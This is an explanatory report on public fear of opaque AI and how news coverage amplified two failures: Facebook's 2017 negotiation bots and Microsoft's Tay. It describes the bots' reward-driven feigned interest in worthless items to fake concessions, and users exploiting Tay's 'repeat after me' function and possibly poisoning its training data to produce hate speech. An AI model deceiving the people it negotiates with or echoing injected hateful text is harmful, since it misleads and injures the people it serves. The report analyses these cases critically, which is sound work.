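# Public fear of AI systems that cannot be understood, and the part played by news of AI failures

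## What AI opacity is and how news could spread fear of it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is opaque when people cannot see or follow the reasons for its outputs. In a black box system, anyone can observe the inputs and outputs, but no outsider, and sometimes nobody at all, can trace the inner workings. Many people find such systems worrying. A common claim is that news reports of AI failures contribute to this worry by making people afraid of AI because nobody can understand it, and more afraid than the facts warrant. The usual examples are the Facebook negotiation bots of 2017, which headlines credited with a secret language, and Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016.

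### How a system becomes opaque

Most of the AI systems in question are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A neural network turns its input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a question, into numbers and passes them through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. For example, with inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2. If the rule is to replace negative results with zero, the unit passes on a zero. The numbers in the last layer represent the answer, which in a chatbot is a probability for each word that might come next.

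A training program, not a person, sets the network's weights, which start out random. For each training example, a formula scores how far the network's output is from the right answer. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error, and the program adjusts all the weights that way. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network does well on examples it was not trained on. The networks behind chatbots have billions of weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

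The makers of a neural network can print out every one of its numerical weights and still not know why it gave a particular answer. In an ordinary program for loan applications, a programmer can point to the line that refuses anyone below a certain income. A neural network has no such line, and its refusal results from an enormous number of small multiplications. A single weight means little apart from the rest, and one unit often takes part in many unrelated calculations. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside trained networks, has explained parts of this process but far from all of it.

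In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training adjusts it towards those that earn a higher score, called the reward. A program that learns to haggle, for example, might earn points for the value of the goods it ends up with. Its designers choose the reward but leave the method open, so the program may find a way of scoring that they did not expect. The risk is greater with an AI agent, which takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, to reach a goal. A person can weigh a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may delete files before anyone checks what it is doing.

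Opacity also has causes other than the arithmetic. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three forms of it in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). The simplest is secrecy. The company behind COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, treats its formula as a trade secret, so a defendant cannot check how it arrived at a score. The second is a lack of technical literacy. If a government published the full code of the program that calculates welfare payments, most claimants would be unable to read it. The third comes from the scale and nature of machine learning itself. Burrell's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would explain an 8 by its two loops, but the network does not divide the task into loops and strokes, and a picture of its weights means little even to an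 expert.

The digit network is the only one of these systems that fits the phrase "nobody understands it". Disclosure would end the secrecy around COMPAS, and a competent adviser could explain the welfare code to a claimant, but neither disclosure nor an adviser could explain why the network mistook a 4 for a 9. Journalists can call any of these systems a "mysterious algorithm", so some frightening stories about black boxes are really about companies that won't disclose how their systems work.

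### Why a small failure might cause great alarm

Psychologists were measuring how people judge unfamiliar technologies decades before chatbots, and Paul Slovic summarised this work in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In the psychometric approach he described, people rate dozens of hazards on scales such as how new each one is, how far people can control it, how well science understands it and how many it could kill at once. Answers on many of these scales rise and fall together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis can reduce them to a few underlying dimensions. Slovic reported two main ones. "Dread" covers lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The "unknown" factor covers hazards that are new, that people cannot observe, that science understands poorly or whose harm is delayed. Nuclear power scored high on both.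 In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked it the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

An opaque AI system would seem to belong in the same corner, because it is new, its workings are hidden, and people may doubt that they could stop it. But dread was more closely tied than the unknown factor to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated. If AI follows that pattern, a system whose answers nobody can explain should trouble people less than one they think nobody can control, and a news report that confuses the two could frighten readers more than the opacity would. However, *Public health crisis as a stress test* analysed three datasets on how Americans saw COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them, and found that nine established measures did not always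 group into dread and the unknown.

People also tend to see a technology as safer when they see it as more useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies the psychometric approach to AI, describes this as a consistent pattern in earlier research on other technologies. A story that makes a chatbot look useless might therefore raise fear of it, even if it reports no danger.

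Slovic also helped develop the best-known account of how a single event can change public feeling. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why events that experts rate as minor sometimes cause great public concern. They borrowed the idea of a signal from communications theory. In their account, news of an accident or leak travels through "amplification stations", which include scientists, regulators, the news media, campaign groups and circles of friends. Each station lets through only some of what it receives, strengthens or weakens it, attaches values and symbols to it, and sends on a new message. People act on the message that reaches them, perhaps by avoiding a product or demanding new rules, and those actions have further effects, which other people notice in turn.

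Kasperson and colleagues' main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They thought it unlikely that the radiation would kill anyone. Yet the accident devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power, and may have raised concern about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Competitors can suffer too. After Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than a quarter, and the drop affected all producers, including French rivals who had at first celebrated the recall. Among the things that amplify a risk, they listed the volume of information, open dispute between experts, dramatic presentation and symbolic associations, such as the mushroom cloud for nuclear energy.

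In their account, how much an event alarms people depends partly on what it seems to portend. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people regard railways as familiar and well understood. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign that nobody understands or controls the risk, since worse may then follow. By the same reasoning, a harmless failure in an opaque AI system could reasonably worry people more than a harmful one in a machine whose faults engineers can find and fix.

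Kasperson and colleagues offered all this as a "fledgling" framework that still needed testing. In the framework, stations can weaken a signal as well as strengthen it. They thought stations had weakened the signals about indoor radon, smoking and driving without seat belts, which were serious hazards that aroused little interest. Because the framework allows for both outcomes, it can describe any level of public fear after the event. It therefore cannot show on its own that news reports raised that fear.

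*The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), one attempt to apply it to AI, used Twitter data from 2007 to 2018, a period that includes both Tay and the Facebook bots. The risk that Twitter users associated with AI was mostly existential risk, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity. This concern became popular after the last quarter of 2014 and came from experts' public statements "instead of actual disasters". Twitter users are only a small section of the public, and newspapers may well have carried the experts' warnings to them. Still, if the press spread fear in those years, it may have done so more by reporting warnings than by reporting failures.

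### What a news report can do to its readers

Media researchers have narrower terms for how news might affect people. One is framing, the choice of what a report stresses and how it describes it. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, in a way that favours a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally and what to do about it. If a chatbot insults a customer, for example, one reporter may write about a firm that skipped its tests, and another about a machine that its makers had lost control of. Every sentence in both articles could be accurate, but the second would direct blame at AI rather than at a careless company.

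Wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as one in which 400 people would die, 22 per cent chose it. Entman cautioned, however, that a frame researchers find in an article may not influence its readers, who bring their own ideas to it.

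Agenda setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, looked for it in the American presidential campaign of 1968. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then compared the answers with coverage in the newspapers, magazines and television news that served the town in the same weeks. The emphasis the media gave the main issues and the importance voters gave them had a correlation of 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match. That figure compares voters as a group with the media as a group, across a small number of issues, and McCombs and Shaw said it did not prove the effect. Events such as the Vietnam War could have drawn the attention of both editors and voters. Agenda setting also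 concerns how much attention people give an issue, so heavy coverage of AI failures could make people consider AI important without making them more afraid of it.

### Three links to check

The claim against the press conflates all these effects. It is true only if the coverage exaggerates and changes attitudes, and the resulting fear exceeds the technical risk. Any of these could be true without the others.

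Researchers can look for exaggeration by comparing a news report with the original record of the event, such as a company's own account or a technical paper, and by counting alarming frames across thousands of articles. The amount of bad news alone is weak evidence of exaggeration, because some of it is deserved. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, credit investigative journalists with helping to expose real problems, including those of COMPAS and the Dutch child benefit scandal. They also observe that many of the sources in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, are newspaper articles. The database is therefore a poor standard for judging press coverage, since it is likely to omit failures that no journalist noticed.

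Studying articles alone cannot show whether coverage changes attitudes. Surveys can show whether fear rose along with coverage, but they have the same problem as the Chapel Hill study. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to read different reports and attribute any later difference in their answers to the reports, at least for the short time that most experiments last. The claim is also that opacity in particular makes people afraid. Someone may instead fear AI because of jobs or privacy, and a report of a failure may simply persuade them that the product is bad. To test whether opacity causes the fear, an experiment has to keep the failure the same and vary whether people get an explanation of it. There is little research of any kind on this link. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular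 tasks, found many studies of how people perceive the risks but a lack of systematic research on how those perceptions form.

Excess fear is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires some measure of how much fear would be right. Court findings and official inquiries provide a measure for damage already done. For opacity itself, technical tests can show how much of a system's behaviour researchers can explain. Expert opinion is a weaker measure, because an expert's rating is still a judgement and people who build a technology may view it too favourably. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, AI experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public.

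Kasperson and colleagues would object to this comparison, because they denied that there is a "true" risk to set against a socially "distorted" one. A technical estimate usually multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, and they argued that this leaves out things people care about with good reason, such as whether they chose the risk and who has to bear it. In their view, a public outcry can bring the experts' estimate closer to the full harm. This is a strong objection, but it does not justify every fear. The record of an event can disprove the belief that a pair of chatbots plotted in a secret language. The fear that people will one day be unable to correct or stop an AI system is harder to check because it is a forecast without a long run of past cases to test it against, so it has to be judged by the quality of the reasons for it.

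## The Facebook negotiation bots of 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published a paper about chatbots that bargained over imaginary books, hats and balls. Seven weeks later British newspapers were treating the work as a warning about dangerous machines, and an Australian television channel called it an emergency. The paper and Facebook's announcement record what the researchers knew and did before they had any bad publicity to answer.

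### How the bots learned to bargain

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, set out to build a program that could negotiate in ordinary English. They first collected examples by paying American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to divide a few items with a partner by typing messages. Workers earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a perfect score. This produced 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios, where a scenario is one pool of items and the values each side puts on them.

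Each pool held five to seven items, worth 10 points in total to each player. Players could see what each item was worth to them but not to their partner. They scored nothing if they reached no deal or if they entered two different versions of what they had agreed.

Suppose the pool is one book, two hats and three balls. Player A values the book at 1, each hat at 3 and each ball at 1, which adds up to 10. Player B values the book at 4, the hats at nothing and each ball at 2, which also adds up to 10. If A takes both hats and B takes the rest, A scores 6 and B scores 10. If each took one hat instead, A would lose 3 points and B would gain nothing, though the split might look fairer. A good negotiator has to find out from the conversation how the other player values the items.

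The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the workers. It learned to use the item values and the conversation so far to predict the next word a person would type, and at the end of the conversation it predicted how the items would be split. The bot wrote fluent English but bargained badly because it compromised too readily.

They then tried two ways of making the bot bargain harder, one of which was reinforcement learning. The bot held 4,086 practice conversations with a copy of the imitation bot, and after each one the training program compared its score with its average so far. The program then gave every word the bot had written a weight of 0.95ⁿ × (score − average), where n is the number of words between that word and the end of the conversation. If the bot has been averaging 5 points and scores 6, its last word gets a weight of 1 and a word ten places earlier gets about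 0.6, and training makes all of its words a little more likely in similar situations. A score of 4 would make them less likely.

The other method was to plan ahead. Before sending a message, the bot generated ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result. The table lists the points each of the four versions scored, followed by its opponent's points. Failed negotiations count as zero.

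| Version of the bot | Against the imitation bot | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning ahead | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both methods | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods beat the imitation bot easily but had a harder time against people. It tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked on the imitation bot, but many people preferred to walk away with nothing. It still outscored its human partners, 4.6 points to 4.2. However, two people bargaining with each other averaged 6.0 points each, so both sides would probably have done better with a human opponent. Facebook's announcement of 14 June generously described this bot's performance as matching that of human negotiators.

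### Why the bots drifted away from English

Only the final split of the items affects the score. In the example, A earns 6 points for the two hats whether it writes "I need both hats" or "hats hats to me to me", so the reward does nothing to keep the bots writing in English.

In the published experiment, only one bot, A, kept learning during the practice sessions. Its partner, B, had learned only from human conversations and did not change. If A's messages stopped resembling what people write, B would probably misread them and A would lose points, which indirectly helped keep A's messages close to human language. When both bots are learning, this check disappears. B can adjust to A's odd phrases and A to B's, so the pair can settle on any habit that earns points.

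Lewis and his co-authors had tried training both bots, but wrote that this "led to divergence from human language". They therefore kept one bot fixed and gave the learning bot a round of imitation training on the human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The bots that bargained with people were trained with both safeguards, and few of the people seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine.

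This movement away from ordinary language is called language drift. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a gradual loss of both grammar and meaning in bots that train only to complete a task. Repetition is a common symptom. Training rewards every word in a successful conversation, whether or not the word helped, so a phrase such as "to me" can become more frequent just because it was there. If the bot repeats the phrase and still gets its deal, training does not penalize further repetition. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) also found repetition in bots trained on reward alone in a translation game.

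In that experiment, rewarding a bot for fluent text reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve the meaning of the messages. A bot can produce grammatical sentences whose words no longer mean what a reader would take them to mean, and this is harder to notice than gibberish. Lu and his co-authors instead copied the bot, trained the copy briefly on the task, had the original imitate the copy's messages, and repeated the process. In their tests, this reduced drift and improved performance on the task.

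*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes the same mechanism in current models as in the Facebook bots. Training often rewards a correct final answer without rewarding or penalizing the wording of the reasoning before it.

### How the story spread

The early coverage was mostly about bargaining. On the day of Facebook's announcement, *Chatbots learn how to negotiate and drive a hard bargain* (Reynolds, 2017), in New Scientist, described the bots as "bartering and deceiving" their way to better terms. Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic was more interested in the sentence about divergence from human language, which she called "a buried line". On 16 June, *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (Poetry Foundation, 2017) recommended her article to people interested in poetry. On 19 June, The Next Web put the claim in a headline, *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language*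 (2017), though the article itself called the language "mostly gibberish".

Neither the paper nor Facebook's announcement contains the transcript that later made the bots famous. The earliest known source for it is LaFrance's second article, published on 20 June, which survives in Nextgov's reprint, *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). In it a bot called Alice repeats "balls have zero to me to me to me" with small variations, and another, Bob, answers with strings of "i" and "everything else" followed by rows of full stops. LaFrance wrote that many readers of her first article had reacted with nervous wonder, and she asked whether machines with their own language were not "actually terrifying". There was therefore already some unease in June, before any reports of a panic or a shutdown.

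Wilson (2017) covered the story on 14 July for Fast Company's design section. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site that later reconstructed the coverage, gives his headline as "AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand. Should We Stop It?" He had interviewed the paper's first author, Mike Lewis, and a co-author, Dhruv Batra, who told him that there had been "no reward to sticking to English language". Snopes, an American fact-checking site, found hardly any fear-mongering in Wilson's article. But the article did suggest that the bots might be the most sophisticated negotiation software on the planet, even though people had walked away from the best of them without a deal in more than 40% of negotiations.

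A quarrel between Elon Musk and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then made the subject topical. On 15 July Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Once people became aware of it, he said, they would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". Zuckerberg called such talk "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". People who became more afraid of AI that summer may have been responding to Musk as much as to the bots.

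Reports soon added the claim that Facebook had shut the AI down. On 28 July, IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017) said that the AI was so good at its job that "the plug was pulled". BOOM traced how a similar version reached India. The website Inquisitr published it on 29 July, and Tech Times followed on 30 July, citing Inquisitr. The news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian outlets that carried the story took it from IANS. By then, Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* was reporting that the bots had defied their code and that "things got out of hand". This closely resembles the chain of amplification stations that Kasperson and colleagues described, in which each station passes on a changed message.

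The largest wave of coverage came on 31 July and 1 August. One widely shared headline was "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language". The Mirror quoted an expert's warning that "robot intelligence is dangerous", and the Telegraph ran a similar story. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?*, a correction in which the researcher Zachary Lipton criticised the hype, reported that the Sun had asked "Are machines taking over?" and that Australia's Seven News had announced the "artificial intelligence emergency". Some articles carried pictures of menacing robots, although the bots were only text programs.

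Corrections began almost at once. Gizmodo, a technology site, published one on 31 July, the same day that Batra complained on Facebook about "clickbaity and irresponsible" coverage. The Register, Snopes and the BBC followed on 1 August. The BBC told readers that the story was nothing to worry about, in an article that a Ghanaian radio station reposted as Citi 97.3 FM's *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017). Other newspapers were still spreading the story as these corrections appeared. The next day, The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) reported on the correction.

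Several corrections contained new mistakes. The BBC said that Facebook had programmed the bots to experiment with language, which the paper does not support. The Register blamed a software bug, but the training had worked as written, and the bots were not rewarded for using English. Gizmodo repeated Fast Company's statement that the bots were a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, wrote that the bots earned points for efficiency, but they earned points only for the items they won.

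The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) still has the misleading words "shut down" in its headline, even though a corrective note at the end stresses that the researchers were not afraid of the results. The article's description of robots that "appeared to chant at each other" reappeared on 3 August in Netimperative's *Facebook seeks to calm AI fears after bots 'invent own language'* (2017), which was meant to reassure people.

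Although corrections had been available for four years, the false version of the story returned in 2021 in social media posts that presented it as recent, often with pictures of frightening robots. Sorokopud (2021), in *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic*, pointed out that the experiment dated from 2017 and involved no physical robots. He counted only hundreds of interactions with the posts, so the revival may have been small.

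### What was true, distorted and false

The claim that the bots invented a language was partly true, and journalists did not make it up. Facebook itself wrote in its announcement that the bots had "developed their own language for negotiating". Whether "language" is the right word depends on how loosely one uses it. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), accepted it in the sense in which people speak of machine language, but doubted that the bots had anything like the sentence structure of a human language. He also predicted that their system would soon disappear.

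Some headlines called the bots' exchanges a "secret language", which wrongly suggested that the bots wanted to hide something. Nothing in the training rewarded concealment, and the researchers had the full text of every message. There is also no evidence for the headline claim that the bots gave up English because it was slow. The reward did not favour short messages, and repeating "to me" eight times does not save words.

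The claim that Facebook shut the system down distorted something that did happen. Lewis told Snopes that the team had stopped the experiments in which the bots misused English words and had then changed the training. The project continued. Wilson told BOOM that reprogramming the bots had probably meant shutting them down for a moment, and that "literalism is difficult" here. Batra objected that by this definition, researchers shut down AI whenever they stop a job on a computer. But a reader who sees "shut down" in a headline about runaway robots will imagine an emergency.

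The dates also suggest that there was no emergency. The team had dealt with the drift before 14 June, when Facebook released the code to the public, which it probably would not have done if it had feared the bots. IANS nevertheless placed the incident a few days after the late-July quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg.

Reports that the engineers panicked were false. Lewis denied them, though an employee's denial after a week of bad publicity would not settle the matter alone. The June paper is better evidence. It mentions the divergence in a single sentence, as the reason for keeping one bot fixed, before giving the reward formula, and it shows no sign of alarm. None of the reports that mentioned panic cited a witness to it.

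Nobody established whether humans could understand the messages. Lewis told Snopes that the bots had "a simple language" that was hard for people to understand. Batra gave Wilson an example of how such a code might work: saying "the" five times could mean wanting five copies of an item. Snopes and Gizmodo took this to mean that the messages were easy to understand once explained, but Batra's example was hypothetical, and no published account translates the transcript.

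The best evidence that the messages meant anything comes from a Facebook spokesperson, who told LaFrance that conversations like Alice and Bob's sometimes still ended in a successful deal. This is weak evidence unless we know how often that happened. One book, two hats and three balls can be divided between two players in 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways, so two bots that each named a split at random would agree about once in 24 attempts. If both habitually gave Bob the balls, they would agree much more often, even if their messages carried no information.

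### When people can read an invented code

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), again including Batra, tested readability directly in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. Their two bots started with meaningless symbols instead of English and had to invent their own code.

The bots played a guessing game with 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One bot saw the object. The other had to find out two of its features, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions and getting a one-symbol answer to each. Both bots received a reward if the guess was right and a penalty if it was wrong. The researchers trained the pair on 80 per cent of the objects and kept the rest for testing.

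In the first version each bot had 64 symbols to choose from. The answering bot mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a name for the whole object. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a filled red triangle. The bots got every training object right, but they named both features of new objects correctly only 25.6 per cent of the time. Knowing the names of some objects did not help anyone work out the name of another, so a researcher could have written down the whole list and still been unable to read a message about a new object.

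The researchers then cut the vocabulary to three symbols for questions, one for each kind of feature, and 12 for answers, one for each possible value. This seemed likely to produce a sensible code. The bots again got every training object right, but their code was still very hard to interpret because the meaning of an answer depended on the task and on the other answer in the conversation. Success on new objects rose only to 38.5 per cent.

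A readable code appeared when the researchers reduced the answering bot to four symbols and erased its memory between questions. Since this bot could no longer tell the first question from the second, each symbol had to mean the same thing in both rounds. One of the questioner's symbols always stood for a question about shape, and the answer "1" to a question about colour always meant blue. A person could use a short table of meanings to predict what the bots would say about an object they had never seen. The bots also did much better on new objects, scoring 74.4 per cent.

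The bots succeeded completely in training in all three versions, so a high score does not show that people can follow the bots' messages. The messages became readable because of limits that the researchers imposed, and the Facebook bots had no such limits. They could choose from a large stock of English words and keep track of the conversation, and when both bots were learning, nothing tied those words to their usual meanings. The headline writers had no evidence that the bots' code was beyond human understanding, but such a code was possible.

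Statistical analysis may recover some of the meaning of a code that nobody can simply read. Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *From Grunts to Grammar*, trained pairs of software agents to find and pick up items on a small grid while exchanging symbols with no fixed meaning. They used a standard statistical method to recover facts such as an item's position from the messages more often than chance. An agent paired with a copy of itself often failed at the task, because it had learned to respond to its partner's symbols but not to the ones it sent. It is therefore a doubtful example of a speaker with a secret language.

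### The finding about deception

The paper highlighted a more troubling result than the drift. It reported that the bots had "learnt to deceive" although nobody had designed them to. In "numerous cases", a bot appeared interested in an item that was worthless to it and later gave the item up as though making a concession.

In the example the researchers printed, a bot and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. To the bot, each hat was worth 5 points and the other items were worth nothing. The bot first offered the ball in return for everything else, including the four books it had no use for. The person refused. The bot then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person agreed. The bot scored 10 points and the person 6.

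This is weaker evidence of deceit than the paper's wording suggests. The researchers did not report how often it happened or whether the imitation bot did the same. Opening with a demand for nearly everything is also common in haggling, and the bot made no false statement. It did not need any idea of what the person believed, because its planning method chose whichever message led to the highest average score in simulated conversations. If asking for too much and then retreating tended to end well, the method would choose that. Still, the person could easily have come away thinking they had won a concession. The researchers had also told participants that they were bargaining with other people, which gave them less reason to suspect a tactic that a machine had found by trial and error.

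Journalists noticed the bots' feigned interest in June. IBTimes UK reported in the headline of *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans* that the AI then "started to lie", and CXM, a marketing site, ran *Facebook Teaches Bots How to Negotiate. They Learn to Lie Instead* (2017). By the end of July, the headlines were about the bots' gibberish instead. The Independent still mentioned the feigned interest, but only near the end of its article.

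Lewis assured Snopes that AI systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". That was true of his bots, and their deception matters because people gave them the goal of scoring points but did not choose the method. Batra described the general problem better in his Facebook post, writing that agents "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward". The drift into gibberish was one such way, and anyone who read a line of it could tell something had gone wrong. But the false concessions were in good English, and the person on the other side could not have spotted them without knowing how many points the books were worth to the bot.

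## Microsoft's Tay in 2016

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had posted messages denying the Holocaust, praising Hitler and insulting a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. Unlike the Facebook bots, Tay caused real harm in public, so the story was alarming without invented details, though journalists could still get the reason for the failure wrong.

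### From launch to apology

People could talk to Tay on Twitter and on the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe. Microsoft described it both as research into "conversational understanding" and as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24, and promised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. On launch day, Fortune (2016) noted that Microsoft had not specified what types of AI it had used. The company disclosed only that it had mined public data and employed writers, including improvisational comedians.

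Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day's events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11 a.m. users of /pol/, a board on the website 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people, started a thread about Tay. For hours they taunted the bot more or less at random, which got some laughs but, in Thomas's view, did not corrupt it. Shortly before 5 p.m. a Twitter user discovered by accident that Tay would repeat anything typed after the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board. Other users turned to a picture game in which Tay circled a face in a photograph and added a comment. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* described Tay's response when they sent it a picture of Hitler's face.

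Microsoft first explained, as Ingram (2016) reported on 24 March, that Tay was a machine learning project and "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". A day later Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). He wrote that his team had built in "a lot of filtering", studied how diverse groups of users interacted with the bot and stress-tested it under various conditions, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". He said the team had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", for which Microsoft took full responsibility.

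These two explanations do not quite match. The first suggests that Tay learned bad language, and the second suggests that attackers found a security hole. Lee did not identify the vulnerability. Microsoft switched Tay back on a week after the launch and quickly withdrew it again.

### Copying and learning

Tay could have produced offensive tweets by repeating what a user had just dictated or by learning from its conversations, and the evidence for dictation is much better. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, compared the dictation to recording your own voice on tape, playing it back and announcing that the machine is alive. According to the blog's *Repeat After Me*, users then circulated a screenshot of only the last line, so Tay seemed to have made the remark unprompted.

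Ottenheimer reported that he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets and that users had "almost always" dictated the objectionable ones. But he published only a small sample, which he described as non-random, so readers could not check the proportion. The Verge, in a report that Zeus News reprinted, searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, but some of the weirder ones were not.

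It is less clear whether the dictated text had any lasting effect. Thomas at first wrote that Tay had absorbed the phrases and reused them in later conversations, but he withdrew this the same day because he had looked for examples and found none. BuzzFeed News reported that trolls had used the repeating game to manipulate Tay "into learning hate speech". The examples it described were of Tay repeating a phrase or captioning a picture on the spot, which does not require any learning.

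In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas also argued that the function came from ALICE, an old open-source chatbot that answers from hand-written rules, and inferred that Microsoft had reused those rules without checking them properly. His evidence is weaker than the "scientific proof" Ottenheimer called it. When Thomas typed "repeat after me" into a public version of ALICE, it answered with three dots, and it echoed his text only after a different command, "repeat this".

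The evidence that Tay learned from its users comes mostly from Microsoft. In September 2016 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Quartz that AI had to withstand a "corpus attack", which pollutes the text a system learns from. In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American research organisation, released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Its *Case Studies Page* says, under "Tay Poisoning", that Tay used its conversations as training data and that a coordinated group corrupted them. The entry deserves some weight because Microsoft drew on its experience with Tay for the catalogue, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. However, the entry gives no technical details and cites only Lee's apology and a magazine article.

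Others doubted that Tay had learned anything from its conversations that day. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, found that a witty-looking reply was an exact copy of a tweet from a month earlier, and argued that many of the worst replies also came from the old tweets used to build the bot. On this account, Tay was toxic before anyone spoke to it. Microsoft's page on Tay, which Hobson quoted, described the public data as cleaned and filtered. If Smerity was right, the cleaning missed a great deal, but one copied reply is not enough to show how much.

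Tay's best-known tweet that nobody had dictated came when a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered that he "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas thought this was typical of a program that joins phrases from a large store of text without understanding them. Outsiders could establish little about the source of the phrases, which might have come from old tweets or from that day's users.

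Outsiders disagreed about what kind of program Tay was. Smerity guessed that it used a neural network. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) described it as built on the technology of XiaoIce, Microsoft's popular Chinese chatbot, which searched stored conversations and ranked the possible replies. An anonymous commenter on Thomas's blog, who claimed to have worked on Tay, called it "a search engine". The difference matters for opacity because an engineer could trace a stored reply to its source, but not a sentence that a neural network had composed.

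### A victim, a threat or a mirror

Neff and Nagy wanted to know what Twitter users thought Tay was. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different person, that commented on the bot's behaviour or personality between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and then compared their separate impressions to find blind spots. Their phenomenological approach is meant to describe how people experience something, not how many people share each view.

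The study found two broad themes in users' reactions to Tay. In the first, Tay was a victim, a naive machine that people had corrupted. Some users saw the bot as a mirror, and one asked why Microsoft should apologise when it had only reflected what people find funny. Others blamed millennials, the generation Tay was supposed to imitate, or compared Tay with Donald Trump. In the second theme, Tay was a threat. Users mentioned the Terminator films and Ultron, a murderous robot from Marvel comics, and some suspected that the bot was studying human weaknesses to control society.

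Neff and Nagy did not count the tweets in each theme, so their study doesn't show whether fear was common. It is also hard to tell a frightened tweet about the Terminator from a joke. But in the five "threat" comments they printed, people worried about machines that copy human vices or get out of control. None complained that nobody could explain how Tay worked. This is a small piece of evidence that a frightening AI story can spread even when opacity isn't what frightens people.

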